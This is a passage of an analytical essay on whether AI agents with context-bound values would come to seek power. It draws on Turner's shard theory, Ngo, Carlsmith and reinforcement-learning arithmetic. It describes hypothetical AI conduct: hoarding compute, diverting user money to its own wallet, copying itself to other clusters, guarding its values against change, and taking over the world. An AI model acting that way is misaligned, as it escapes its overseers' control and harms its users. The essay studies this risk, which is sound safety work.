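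In the computing example, the AI might have learned to share in situations where another user was waiting. If it is now debugging a program overnight and nobody is waiting, its value for sharing may be inactive. The weight on sharing is then zero, so any positive weight on passing tests leads the AI to keep the allocation, even though the value for sharing would have lost 0.8.

But some events could reliably activate an opposing value. Thorstad describes walking a dog that picks up something disgusting and drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat the thing until Thorstad asks, and then prefers to drop it. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down is a sign that something may go badly wrong if the AI continues, so even values that had favored continuing might now favor stopping.

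This protection depends on someone noticing the problem and making the request, so the dog can still eat whatever its owner doesn't see. Under the more general standard in the essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an AI's restraint (something like virtue or respect for moral rules) has to hold on every input the AI actually receives that gives it an opportunity for dangerous behavior. The AI's values don't have to be especially human-like or work in situations that never come up. But it could be hard to tell in advance which situations will matter, because an opportunity to gain access or computing power may look like a routine part of a job.

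If the opposing value is inactive, the agent loses a reason to hold back but doesn't gain a new reason to seek power, so how much power it seeks still depends on its active values. An agent trying to pass tonight's tests could use a few more hours of computing time but has little use for a data center. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, where extra computing power might help in principle but the AI may not have time to hack into anything to get it. So an agent could easily make small gains in power while its opposing values are inactive. For it to make very large ones, those gains would also need to serve some active value, and to do so in the time available.

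### Ways of gaining power that no value opposes

Even an active opposing value may fail to stop an agent that can get power in some other way. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with an even chance of success. If she succeeded, she would have to leave the country and live under a new identity. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present job, minds lying and stealing, and wants to avoid failing, as well as on how much she wants the money.

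Some made-up scores show how these combine. Suppose staying in her job is worth 0.5 to her, having the money 0.9 and a failed attempt 0. With an even chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.45, so she stays even if she has no scruples. If her chance of success rises to 90 percent, the attempt is worth 0.81, and she makes it unless her scruples are strong enough to stop her. If her dislike of lying and stealing takes 0.4 off the value of succeeding, the attempt is worth 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.4), or 0.45, and she stays. But if she finds a method that is equally likely to work and that she minds only half as much, the attempt is worth 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 0.63, and she tries to take the money.

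Carlsmith thinks a superintelligent AI might be in this position if it could take over the world easily and in many different ways. It would have little fear of failure, and it could probably find a method its inhibitions allowed. A mild preference for having power rather than its best alternative could then be enough to make it try. Without such an advantage, Carlsmith finds it much less clear that an AI would have sufficient reason to try. Tarsney's exception for nearly absolute power rests on similar reasoning.

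Having many possible methods lets an AI avoid conflict with some of its values, but not all of them. An AI with a value against lying can look for a plan without lies. If it has a strong value against people losing control of their future, changing the method won't remove the conflict, because every plan for taking that control has the same result. The AI would take over only if this value were inactive, too weak to matter, or too narrow to cover what the plan does.

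Less capable systems also have harmless-looking ways to gain power. An AI can ask for more computing time or accept wider access, and few values would conflict with either. This makes it more plausible that agents with many values would often seek some power, but it is only weak evidence that they would seek control over people, because methods that conflict with none of an agent's values will usually be ones that people permit.

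### How much power?

Thorstad compares three degrees of power-seeking in humans. Most people want their monthly pay, far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to gain total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks so few people try to gain total control partly because they expect to fail, but also because most people find ruling the world unappealing.

An agent with an active opposing value could show the same pattern. Suppose the AI can keep an idle machine for another hour or take over another team's whole cluster. Keeping the machine adds 0.05 to its score for passing tests and subtracts 0.02 from its score for sharing. Taking the cluster adds 0.4 and subtracts 0.9. If the two values have equal weight, the AI keeps the machine but leaves the cluster alone. It may make the same choice an hour later, unless its sharing score also depends on how long it has already had the machine.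 This behavior is Goal Pursuit but falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Thorstad argues that an AI's values would have to be much more than slightly wrong to cause a catastrophe. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad describes two ways an AI's values could be wrong enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives far too little importance to some kinds of human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it cares so much about some other goal that an achievable amount of progress on that goal outweighs the harm of disempowering humans.

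Swamping is easiest to imagine when a value has no upper limit. Suppose each extra server adds 0.001 to the score for finding proofs, and taking servers from people lowers the score for an opposing value by 0.8, however many the AI takes. With equal weights, the AI gains on balance from taking more than 800. A value that is fully satisfied once the tests pass could never produce a gain that large.

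Context-bound values could also produce underweighting in a way that Thorstad does not discuss. An AI might give human control plenty of weight in conversations about ethics and almost none while managing a computer network. Thorstad doubts that capable language models would underweight human interests so badly, because they understand morality well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone alive with tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But the question described the harm explicitly, which is when a value against harming people should be active. The refusal is weaker evidence about what a model would do during a long task if the harm were a side effect that nobody had mentioned.

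## How power-seeking could itself become a learned value

An AI may keep an idle machine because it can use the machine to serve a currently active value, such as passing tests. But if keeping machines helped throughout training, on debugging tasks, experiments and customer requests alike, reinforcement learning might strengthen that behavior directly. The AI would then keep the machine without working out what it was for. It would have a learned power-seeking disposition, a tendency to gain power that no longer depends on reasoning from another goal.

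Most of the time, an AI with a learned disposition to seek power would behave like one that works out, for each active value, that having a machine would help. The two differ when power has no use. Suppose each holds a machine and learns that the project ends tonight and nobody will use the machine again. The AI that reasons from its other values will release the machine, but the AI with the learned disposition may keep it.

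If the AI learned a disposition to seek power, the argument would no longer need the premise that the active values recognize and choose the means in the shared core. The disposition would still be a context-bound value, but it might be active in nearly all the situations in which the other values are. The objection that inactive values need not guide planning would then be much weaker, because the value favoring power would rarely be inactive.

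### From useful means to final goals

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed an early version of this idea in *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* (2021). Bostrom's thesis concerns the final goals an AI could have, while Ngo wanted to know which ones training would be likely to produce. He suggests that a wide range of training environments will lead to agents that aim for the same few things. An agent could learn some other final goal and infer that resources would help achieve it, which is close to Bostrom's thesis. Training could also make resources a final goal, because agents with this goal perform better than agents without it.

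Ngo predicts that sufficiently rich and difficult training will produce several such "convergent final goals", including self-preservation, acquiring resources and knowledge, and gaining power. The agent never has to infer that these are useful. Somewhat similarly, people eat when hungry without first working out that food will keep them alive.

Ngo points out that this idea has limits. Training can only instill what its environments reward, so an agent that could not improve itself during training would not come to want self-improvement for its own sake, though it could still work out later that improving itself would be useful. Training also proceeds by small changes, so it is unlikely to instill a strategy that agents rarely stumble on, such as tampering with their own reward. Gathering resources seems much easier to stumble on, because an agent can start by gathering slightly more than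 it needs.

Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, adds that the goals most likely to carry over to new tasks are those that training reinforced in many environments. Making money could be one such goal, since it is useful almost everywhere. But obedience and honesty could be too, because developers try to reward them on every task. If being reinforced in many environments makes a value strong, it should also strengthen some values that oppose power-seeking.

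Ngo cites agents trained by DeepMind as an early example of learning behavior that is useful in many environments. They picked up habits such as experimenting, using simple tools and switching to easier targets. Ngo calls these habits heuristics and distinguishes them from goals. A heuristic leads directly from a kind of situation to a kind of action, while an agent with a goal represents possible outcomes and chooses actions by how good their outcomes would be. A learned power-seeking disposition could take either form. A heuristic might only make the AI reserve too much computing time, but a goal would be much more dangerous because the AI could search for new ways to achieve it.

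In 2022, Turner drew on Ngo's idea in a story about developers who train an AI to make diamonds. Each time the AI completes a task, such as solving a maze or winning a game of chess, it gets to be near a diamond and receives reward. Its diamond shard becomes the strongest because diamonds are present whenever it gets reward. But seeking power helps with many of the tasks, so the AI also develops a power-seeking shard that does not depend on reasoning about diamonds. While its shard for playing video games is active when a video game is nearby, the power-seeking shard is active in most situations, especially those where the AI could gain options or improve its chances of survival. Turner says these details are made up, so the story is not evidence that training works this way. It does show how a disposition toward power could form alongside the value that the developers intended, even if the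 intended value is stronger.

### Turner's six premises

In late 2024 Turner set out the idea as an argument:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. Doing so will reinforce and generalize behavior that completes tasks reliably.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce the AI's power-seeking actions again and again.
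6. The reinforced circuits will probably give priority to gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

Turner concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. The version on Turner's website uses the word "likely" in both the last premise and the conclusion, while the version on the AI Alignment Forum gives each of them only "a decent chance". The weaker wording seems easier to defend, since the first five premises could all be true of an AI that only ever seeks power for its users.

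The premise about autonomy is already largely true, because companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Training probably reinforces whatever behavior reliably completes tasks, although how far that behavior generalizes depends on which situations the network treats as similar.

Whether many tasks involve seeking power depends on what counts as power. Booking time on a machine, getting a password and raising money all increase what an AI can do, and many tasks call for such actions. But if training reinforces these actions, the most direct prediction is that the AI will take more actions like them. Predicting that it will seize control of a company requires a much larger inference.

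An AI also won't necessarily seek power to complete a task just because it could. Training can reinforce power-seeking only after the AI tries it, and the AI can't try to get a larger budget if the task's budget is fixed. Language models probably do try seeking power when they can, because their training data includes many examples of people asking for larger budgets.

### How much does training reinforce gathering resources?

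A numerical example shows how training could reinforce power-seeking again and again. Suppose developers train an AI in ten contexts, and the AI earns a reward in 100 episodes of each. Training then reinforces the value specific to each context 100 times. If the AI reserves extra computing time in 60 percent of all the rewarded episodes, training reinforces that habit 600 times. By this count, the habit should become much stronger than any of the values it served.

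The count holds only if the network treats reserving time for debugging and reserving time for an experiment as the same kind of action. Otherwise the AI would have ten separate habits with 60 reinforcements each. The count also leaves out the 400 rewarded episodes in which the AI did not reserve extra time. Under a policy gradient, these episodes weaken the habit.

Suppose the AI reserves extra time with probability *p*, and a single parameter, the log-odds of doing so, controls *p*. If every reward is 1 and we leave out the small constant α, the REINFORCE rule raises the parameter by 1 − *p* after each rewarded episode with extra time and lowers it by *p* after each rewarded episode without it. When *p* is 0.6 and the AI reserves extra time in 600 of 1,000 rewarded episodes, those 600 raise the parameter by a total of 240 and the other 400 lower it by 240. The changes cancel, so the habit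 is no stronger after 600 reinforcements.

The two pushes cancel because the AI did just as well without the extra time. The count of rewarded episodes cannot reveal this, since it leaves out the failures. Here are three ways in which a context could produce 60 rewarded episodes with extra time and 40 without:

| Successes with extra time | Successes without it | Net push on the habit |
|---|---|---|
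| 60 of 80 tries | 40 of 80 tries | +10 |
| 60 of 75 tries | 40 of 50 tries | 0 |
| 60 of 120 tries | 40 of 50 tries | −10.6 |

In general, the average change per episode is

α · p(1 − p) · (R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the average reward with extra time and R₀ is the average reward without it. Many training methods also subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of what the AI could expect to get, so that an action becomes more likely only when it does better than expected. This makes training less noisy but leaves the average change the same.

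The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the habit becomes more reliable. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the same advantage strengthens the habit about 25 times more slowly when p is 0.99. A habit that is rewarded in ten contexts should become reliable sooner than one rewarded in only one, but it will not end up ten times as strong.

Penalties could teach the AI to gather resources in some contexts but not others. Suppose reserving extra time raises the AI's success rate in eight of the ten contexts and lowers its reward by the same amount in the other two, where the developers penalize waste. If the network learns one general tendency plus an adjustment for each context, the general tendency will grow at first, because eight contexts strengthen it and only two weaken it. The adjustments for the two strict contexts will fall until the AI stops reserving extra time there.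 In an eleventh context, the AI will probably hoard, because it has no adjustment to offset the general tendency.

The advantage also depends on how well the AI already plans. If the AI can reliably tell when extra time would help, a habit of always reserving it adds nothing in those cases and may waste effort in the rest. A final goal of gathering resources would then not improve the AI's performance, which removes Ngo's reason for expecting training to instill that goal. A habit is more useful when planning is slow or unreliable, so it might form early in training, before the AI plans well. Ngo thinks goals learned early could stay strong, much as curiosity and territorial instincts from our animal ancestors still motivate people.

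### Rewarding the means by mistake

Developers might also reward power directly without intending to. Many AI systems learn from a reward function that is learned from people's choices, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a person compares two unfinished attempts at a task and prefers the one in which the AI has secured more computing time, because that attempt is more likely to succeed. A common learning method assumes that the person is judging only what has happened so far, so the reward function it produces treats having computing time as good in itself.

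Even a small error of this kind can matter a great deal. In the paper's main example, an agent can reach a valuable goal only by passing through an unpleasant intermediate state, where it can stay indefinitely. After reaching the goal, it has to wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 100, the intermediate state costs 1 per step, and a full round trip takes 50 steps. Going for the goal repeatedly earns about 2 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function mistakenly scores the intermediate state at 5 instead of −1. Staying there forever appears to earn 5 per step, so an agent that maximizes the learned reward never goes to the goal. By the true reward function, it loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

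This result is about reward functions, and a trained agent doesn't necessarily value whatever its reward function scores highly. But a weak value for power could similarly have a large effect on an agent's behavior if the agent can act on it all the time and can satisfy its stronger values only occasionally.

### Power for whom?

If training does strengthen the gathering of resources, it's still unclear whether the AI would gather them for itself. Turner points out that an AI that reserves a machine might be gaining power temporarily to finish its task, or gaining it for itself. A grader can't tell which by checking the result or how the AI got there. Rewarding the action might strengthen either motive, so Turner suggests giving feedback based on the network's internal activity instead.

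But if the reward fits both motives equally well, it does not favor the selfish one either. The motives differ in what the AI does after the task, when it could hand the machine back or keep it. If every training episode ends when the task does, no reward depends on that choice, and the six premises give no reason to expect one choice over the other. The last premise therefore needs more support, such as evidence that "get more" is easier for networks to learn than "get what the user needs and return it afterward".

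Turner's examples suggest that the disposition could cause trouble even if the AI never thinks of itself as wanting power. In the mild version, the AI reserves a little more computing time than its experiments need, "just in case". It negotiates too aggressively and damages relationships it will need later. When it earns money online for its user, it moves some into a Bitcoin wallet of its own. Apart from the wallet, each decision looks like an innocent mistake at worst. In the severe version, the AI copies itself to another computing cluster in case something happens to the original, and explains that this will help it serve the user. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning in people. The AI might care about its users and believe its own explanation, yet keep taking more power.

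Turner also draws a parallel with sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. People reward answers they approve of, and echoing the user's beliefs is easy for a model to discover and wins approval on many kinds of task. Training might therefore strengthen agreement itself, until the model agrees with users even when it shouldn't. If sycophancy arises this way, training has already turned one widely useful means into a tendency of its own. The parallel is loose, though, because a grader who likes agreement rewards it directly, whereas extra computing time usually earns a reward only by helping with the task. The parallel would be much closer if the reward function rewarded a means as though it were an end, in the way Marklund and colleagues describe.

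Turner made two predictions, intended to cover AI systems built within three years. Compared with other goals, power will be an easy one to steer AI agents toward. Agents will also seek power in situations unlike those they trained in, and in ways that don't seem to be part of a larger plan. Turner admits that the predictions are vague, but would treat their failure as at least some evidence against the hypothesis. (Experiments on language models now bear on both.)

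### Is this just instrumental convergence?

The pseudonymous writer gwern, commenting on turntrout's post, saw no difference between this risk and ordinary instrumental convergence. Both predictions already seemed true to gwern, and were what one would expect of any flexible agent. An AI that has to handle unpredictable requests from billions of people ought to keep some savings and buy a little spare computing power, even if it can't say what it will use them for. People buy insurance and add checks to their code for the same reason. An agent that gave up whenever something cost slightly more than usual would be useless.

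gwern also doubted that calling the desire "intrinsic" meant very much. Every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act. A muscle fires when told to, and one could say that it "intrinsically desires" to fire, but the movement still serves some further purpose. Circuits that always push toward gaining power could likewise be how the agent carries out an instrumental drive.

Another reader asked Turner about this and paraphrased his answer, which was that gwern had the idea backward. In Turner's view, the circuits together make up the larger agent's desire for power, rather than being small agents with desires of their own. The larger agent seeks power without any broader plan that calls for it.

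gwern is right that everyday behavior will not separate the two views, since a sensible reserve looks the same on both. They come apart when the reserve clearly has no further use. Someone who insured a house for good reasons will cancel the policy after selling it, while an agent with a learned disposition might keep paying. A single failure to cancel would not show much, because it could be an oversight. It would be more telling if the agent kept paying after someone reminded it of the sale.

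A third commenter took a position in between, suggesting that seeking power works so often that the AI would be biased toward it and would sometimes seek too much power even when another strategy was better. Such an AI might still respond to reasons most of the time.

On any of these views, an AI could gather resources that don't immediately serve its active values. gwern's prudent agent does so because it might need them later. For predicting behavior across contexts, it may matter less whether the AI wants resources for their own sake than whether it would stop gathering them if evidence showed they were useless.

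### Tokens and keys

Behavioral psychologists describe something similar in people. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behavior before it more likely. Food is a primary reinforcer because it works without prior learning. Money is a conditioned reinforcer because it works only once people have learned to associate it with other reinforcers, and it is called generalized because they associate it with many of them. Tokens that a person can exchange for a choice of snacks or privileges work the same way. *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities*, a review of 31 experiments, includes studies that measured how well tokens work, some of which compared them with primary reinforcers.

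*Placebo hypoalgesia induced by operant conditioning* reports an experiment in which researchers used tokens, social cues or words to reward some reactions to pain and punish others. Both tokens and social cues could produce a placebo effect that reduced pain. The experiment didn't test whether tokens become more effective when they can buy more kinds of things, which is the part of the analogy most relevant to power. It also doesn't show that people keep wanting tokens after they can no longer exchange them.

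A simple artificial agent has come closer to doing that. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to open chests with keys in a game. Thorstad says the agent learned to value collecting keys as well as opening chests. In environments with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad also mentions an agent that was trained where trees were abundant and learned to chop them down as fast as it could. In new environments, this led to deforestation.

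Both agents were competent at what they did. The paper on keys and chests warns that their competence may make such errors more dangerous than a lack of skill, because an agent can use its abilities to pursue the wrong goal. Keys are a fair stand-in for resources, since their only use in the game is to open chests.

Thorstad replies that these errors become rarer and less extreme as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments, much as they do in humans. Many of the examples come from very simple systems, and none is close to the kind of error that would lead an AI to disempower humanity. A language model has learned from text on nearly every subject and can easily explain what is wrong with hoarding keys. When Thorstad suggested the strategy to GPT-4o, it answered that the game gave points for opening chests, so keys were useless unless it used them.

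This is a good reason not to expect a capable model to confuse keys with chests. It is less reassuring about resources in general, because extra resources are useful in so many environments. Wider training corrects a habit of gathering them only if it includes cases where gathering lowers the AI's reward. If spare computing time is useless but taking it carries no penalty, the AI gets the same reward whether or not it takes any, so R₁ − R₀ is zero and the habit stays as it was. Adding more tasks of that kind would not weaken the habit, and adding tasks in which spare time helps would strengthen it. Developers could correct the habit by penalizing the AI for any computing time it reserves and doesn't use, at least in the kinds of task where they remember to add the penalty.

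## Whether an inactive value still shapes the agent's plans

A value that has no influence in a situation gives the agent no reason, in that situation, to gather resources for it. This is the main objection to the argument, and it applies to an AI unless training has given it a general habit of gathering resources.

In the scoring model, an inactive value adds nothing to an action's total, however well the action would serve it. Suppose an AI has twenty values, each active in a different kind of task. Getting a spare machine would set the current task back by 0.2 and produce a gain of 0.05 on each of the twenty values. The total gain would be 1, five times the setback. But while the AI is debugging a program, only its value for debugging counts, and on that value getting the machine loses 0.2 and gains 0.05, so the AI doesn't get it. The same thing happens in the other nineteen kinds of task,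 so the AI never gets the machine.

The objection only removes the extra incentive to seek power that was supposed to come from serving many values at once. If the machine returned 0.3 to the debugging value alone, the AI would still get the machine, and if the same were true in every kind of task, the AI would seek power everywhere, for twenty separate reasons. The AI may also have learned in one kind of task that saving resources is useful and apply that lesson in the next, but this would be due to its planner, not its inactive values.

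Heylighen gives a reason to think the objection applies better to language models than to animals. An organism dies without a steady supply of food and oxygen, and evolution has turned this need into an internal drive toward survival, growth and reproduction. A thirsty animal, for example, will travel a long way to find water. Language models, on this account, have no such drive and take their goals from the user's prompt, so nothing would connect what a model pursues in one context with what it pursues in the next. But a value that is active only occasionally could still provide that connection, because it could be about outcomes far beyond the situations that activate it.

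### Influence and content

The objection is about a value's influence, which is the range of situations in which it affects decisions. A value's influence can differ greatly from its content, which is the range of outcomes it favors.

Suppose an AI has a value for diamonds that is active only in mines. This value could be narrow, so that the AI tries to get diamonds out of whichever mine it is in, or broad, so that while in a mine the AI tries to bring about more diamonds everywhere and at any time.

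| | Narrow content: diamonds in this mine | Broad content: diamonds everywhere, always |
|---|---|---|
| In the mine | Gets a better drill and tries to keep this mine open | May also save money, hire people, or order drills for mines it will never visit |
| Outside the mine | Makes no plans about diamonds | Makes no plans about diamonds, though its earlier arrangements may still be running |

The objection is correct outside the mine, whatever the value's content. Inside the mine, a value with broad content gives the AI a use for almost any lasting resource. An AI with twenty such values could gain some power in each of its twenty contexts, even though only one value was active at a time.

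One way to test which content the AI's value has would be to offer it, in the mine, a choice between one diamond now and ten diamonds next month in a mine on another continent. Watching the AI outside the mine would not reveal this. Training may not determine which content the value has, because if every training episode takes place in one mine and ends when the AI leaves, both kinds of content lead to the same actions and earn the same reward. Shard theory predicts that a value's content extends somewhat in space, since the baby's juice shard can steer the baby toward juice that is out of sight, but it makes no similar prediction about time.

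In Turner's story about an AI trained to make diamonds, one part of the AI's diamond shard favors acquiring diamonds and is active in most situations, while another favors looking at them and is active when some are nearby. The AI may go and look at nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. The first part favors acquiring those 100 diamonds, but the second has more influence at that moment. Turner expects a sufficiently reflective AI to rewrite itself to acquire the diamonds first and look at them afterward, which would serve both parts. This is plausible when the two parts are as compatible as these, but less so when the change would work against one of them.

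The content of values about conduct matters just as much. In a forum discussion of AI systems motivated by virtues, one writer asked whether such a system would work hard now so that it could practice a virtue later, or would practice it now. Power would be of little use to an AI that values being honest in the present conversation, but very useful to one that values there being more honesty in the world.

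### How far ahead the agent looks

A value's content can be broad in space and still very short in time. Another commenter in the same discussion imagined a superintelligent child who always wants to eat as much candy as possible over the next ten minutes and never cares about anything later. Conquering the world and making its industry produce candy would eventually yield far more candy, but it would waste the ten minutes, so the child doesn't try.

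The commenter rightly did not think this made the child easier to align. The child will still fetch a ladder to reach candy on a high shelf, or push someone off the ladder. A fast AI with access to a computer network could also gain much more power in ten minutes than a child could.

Most formal models use a gradual version of the same thing, the discount factor γ that also appears in the measure of power by Turner and colleagues. In the model that Everitt, Filan and colleagues set out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), an outcome *n* steps away counts for γⁿ of what it would count for now. Suppose a resource costs 1 now and brings a gain of 3 after ten steps:

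| Discount factor | Present worth of the gain | Longest wait at which a gain of 3 still repays the cost | Share of total weight on outcomes ten or more steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.80 | 21 steps | 60% |
| 0.85 | 0.59 | 6 steps | 20% |

The break-even discount factor is about 0.90, so the agent with a factor of 0.95 gathers the resource and the agent with 0.85 does not, even though they have the same planner and rate the resource equally. A fairly small difference in how much an active value discounts the future can therefore determine whether the agent gathers anything.

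Many forms of power, however, keep producing gains, so impatience makes them less attractive but not worthless. If a resource brings the same gain at every step from the tenth onward, the impatient agent will give up 1 to get it as long as each gain is more than about 0.76. The patient agent will do so for gains of little more than 0.08.

An impatient agent has little reason to correct its impatience, even if it is clever enough to notice the large long-run losses, because it gives the long run little weight. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that judges possible changes to itself by its present utility function and present discounting will choose to change neither. A child with a longer horizon would spend some of the next ten minutes on investments and get less candy in that time, which is worse by the child's present standard. Further training could still lengthen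 an AI's horizon, since it doesn't need the AI's agreement.

### Foreseeing which values will be active

One reply to the objection is that an agent that understands itself well enough can take its inactive values into account. Turner describes wanting pretzels only when near a bag of them. Someone with this quirk who plans to walk past the bag on the way out of the house will predict that they won't eat any, unless they know that being near the bag will make them want some. An AI that learns to predict what happens next will likewise have to predict its own decisions, because these affect what happens. Turner therefore expects it to learn which situations activate which of its values.

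This seems right as a claim about knowledge, but knowing about a future want is different from having a reason to provide for it. How foresight affects the agent's plans depends on how the agent judges the future.

Suppose the AI in the mine can give up 1 unit now for money that would buy diamonds worth 3 units after ten steps. At a discount factor of 0.95, those diamonds are worth 1.80 units now. But there is an even chance that the AI will be in an office by then, where a different value is active. In that case, it will spend the money on something worth 3 units to that value and nothing to the diamond value.

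| How the AI judges the plan | Worth of the money | Does it save? |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't foresee the change of values | 1.80 | Yes |
| It foresees the change and judges everything by its present value | 0.90 | No |
| It foresees the change and judges each outcome by the value active at that time | 1.80 | Yes |

Foresight can therefore make an agent gather fewer resources. An AI that doesn't foresee the change saves money it may never spend on diamonds. If it does foresee the change and judges by the value it holds now, it saves only when the chance that it will still be pursuing diamonds is above about 56 percent. This counts somewhat against the reply that self-knowledge would push the agent toward power.

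An AI's inactive values count in its planning only if it judges outcomes by the values that will be active when those outcomes occur. People often seem to do this, as when someone buys food for dinner just after a large lunch. But they may also have an active concern for their own comfort this evening. In that case, they are judging by a broad value that is active now, and their inactive hunger only provides information.

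Judging the future by its future values can lead an AI to provide for those values, but it can also lead the AI to choose values that take few resources to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns the highest score. If the agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will then have, typing the command is its best option. Similarly, if a tidy desk fully satisfies the AI's office value, the AI does best to go to the office and stay there, and it hardly needs money.

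Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent able to change its own goals will keep the goal its designers gave it only if it both foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. The result assumes an agent with one utility function at a time and perfect freedom to rewrite it, so it applies only loosely to context-bound values. The AI in the mine doesn't rewrite its values when it walks to the office, but it does choose whether to go there.

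### Keeping rival values inactive

An agent that judges by its present value and foresees that value changing has a reason to prevent the change. The AI could stay out of the office, for example. Turner describes a man who is kind except at one vacation home, where he becomes abusive toward his wife. If he knows this and isn't already there, he will avoid the home and try to get rid of the tendency.

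Lawrence Chan reports a stronger version of this idea as one of the claims of shard theory. Some shards are "agentic", meaning they have specific goals and pursue them strategically in all contexts. A shard for being healthy might steer a person away from the candy store, so that the candy shard never becomes active. Without candy to reinforce it, the candy shard gradually loses influence while the health shard continues to gain it. According to the theory, agentic shards that favor gaining power will end up in control.

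Chan illustrates the loss of influence with a toy model in which each shard has a score and the agent follows a shard with probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. If two shards both have a score of 0, the agent follows each half the time. If reinforcement then raises one score to 3, the agent follows the other shard less than 5 percent of the time, even though its score is still 0.

The model covers only situations in which both shards are active. In a candy store where the health shard has little influence, the candy shard may be as strong as ever. A person who has avoided candy stores for ten years may still fail to resist the candy in one. A shard also loses influence only if reinforcement continues. If developers stop training an AI before they deploy it, avoiding a context keeps the rival value inactive but doesn't weaken it.

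Chan expects that, insofar as shard theory is correct, agents will become more coherent and agentic over time, but doesn't know whether one shard would take control or the shards would merge and reconcile. If they merged, values that oppose taking power could keep some influence over the result.

Agentic shards are also an odd answer to the objection. A shard that behaves strategically in all contexts is never inactive, so the objection never applied to it. If training produces such shards, the case for power-seeking rests mostly on the older argument about agents with a single goal. And the shard that prevails need not favor power. The health shard, for example, gains influence over the person by avoiding stores, which gives the person no more money or access. The man who avoids the vacation home does so to protect his wife from a value he doesn't want.

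### Steps that outlast a value's influence

Even if the AI in the mine can't avoid going to the office, before it leaves it could sign a contract for diamonds or start a program that keeps buying them. Either could work even if diamonds have no influence on its decisions in the office. If the arrangement is certain to hold, the money is worth 1.80 again instead of 0.90, so the AI would still come out ahead if the arrangement added less than 0.80 to the original cost of 1.

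People do this regularly, and the psychiatrist George Ainslie has built a theory of self-control around it. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, Ainslie (2006) reports that experiments on people and animals have repeatedly found that the value of a reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to its delay. This pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, means that a preference between two rewards can reverse merely because time passes, which never happens under a constant discount factor.

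A simple version divides the size of a reward by one plus its delay in days. Suppose a person can have a reward of 4 in ten days or a reward of 8 in thirteen days. Today these are worth 0.36 and 0.57, so the person prefers to wait for the larger one. Nine days later they are worth 2 and 1.6, and the person takes the smaller one. If the person instead discounted rewards by a constant factor of 0.85 per day, the larger one would have been worth more throughout.

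Ainslie describes the result as "limited warfare" among a person's successive motivational states. The option that is dominant now has to include a way to forestall incompatible options that are likely to become dominant later. For example, people take drugs that spoil their appetite, hand their savings to a money manager, or join groups that will put pressure on them.

People can also commit themselves without outside help, by treating one choice as a precedent for many. Suppose the choice between 4 and 8 comes up every ten days, and the person, one day before the smaller reward, expects to choose the same way each time. Over three such choices, the smaller rewards have the higher total discounted value, 2.52 to 2.45. Over four, the larger rewards do, 2.68 to 2.64. A single lapse then seems to put the whole series at risk, which gives the person a reason to resist this one. Ainslie (2013),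 in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, calls this recursive self-prediction, because people's forecasts of their own behavior depend on what they do now and also influence it. The method produces only partial consistency, and Ainslie thinks it makes people compulsive.

This is good evidence that an interest can shape behavior when it is no longer dominant, but weaker evidence about an AI's context-bound values. In Ainslie's account, all of a person's options compete for influence in one internal marketplace, and the long-term interest loses to temptation without becoming fully inactive. A person who gives in to candy usually still cares a little about their health, which lets them see the lapse as a precedent. If an AI's diamond value had exactly zero weight in the office, an appeal to precedent would fail there, and only arrangements that work without the AI's cooperation would survive.

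Those arrangements may not look much like power. Money in an open account can serve many goals, but an AI that expects its values to change has a reason not to keep money there, because it may later spend it on something else. It would do better to lock the money into diamonds. A person who gives their savings to a money manager likewise gives up options. So an active value with broad content could lead an agent to greatly affect the future while leaving itself fewer choices. This wouldn't be reassuring if the arrangement were a program that bought up the world's mines, but it's different from the agent accumulating general-purpose resources that all of its values can use.

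An agent could also try to change itself. In Turner's diamond story, the AI installs tripwires that restore an earlier version of it if its values drift away from diamonds, and it sets limits on how strongly its other shards can activate. To do this, the AI must understand its own workings in detail and have permission, or stolen access, to alter them. The diamond shard must also be in control when the AI gets the chance. Turner mentions that another shard might use the same opportunity to stage an "internal coup".

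### Must an agent keep its goals?

The replies about rival values assume that an agent has reason to keep its present values in control. This applies Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity to a single value. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it has not yet failed when it gives up the goal, and it no longer has the goal afterward.

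A critic of the paper illustrates the problem by simplifying one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press the button. On the first day she paints as she should, and on the second she has no goal to paint anything, so by the paper's account she has done nothing irrational. The critic disagrees because Marian still wants the wall to be blue when she decides not to press the button, so she is refusing a necessary means to her goal.

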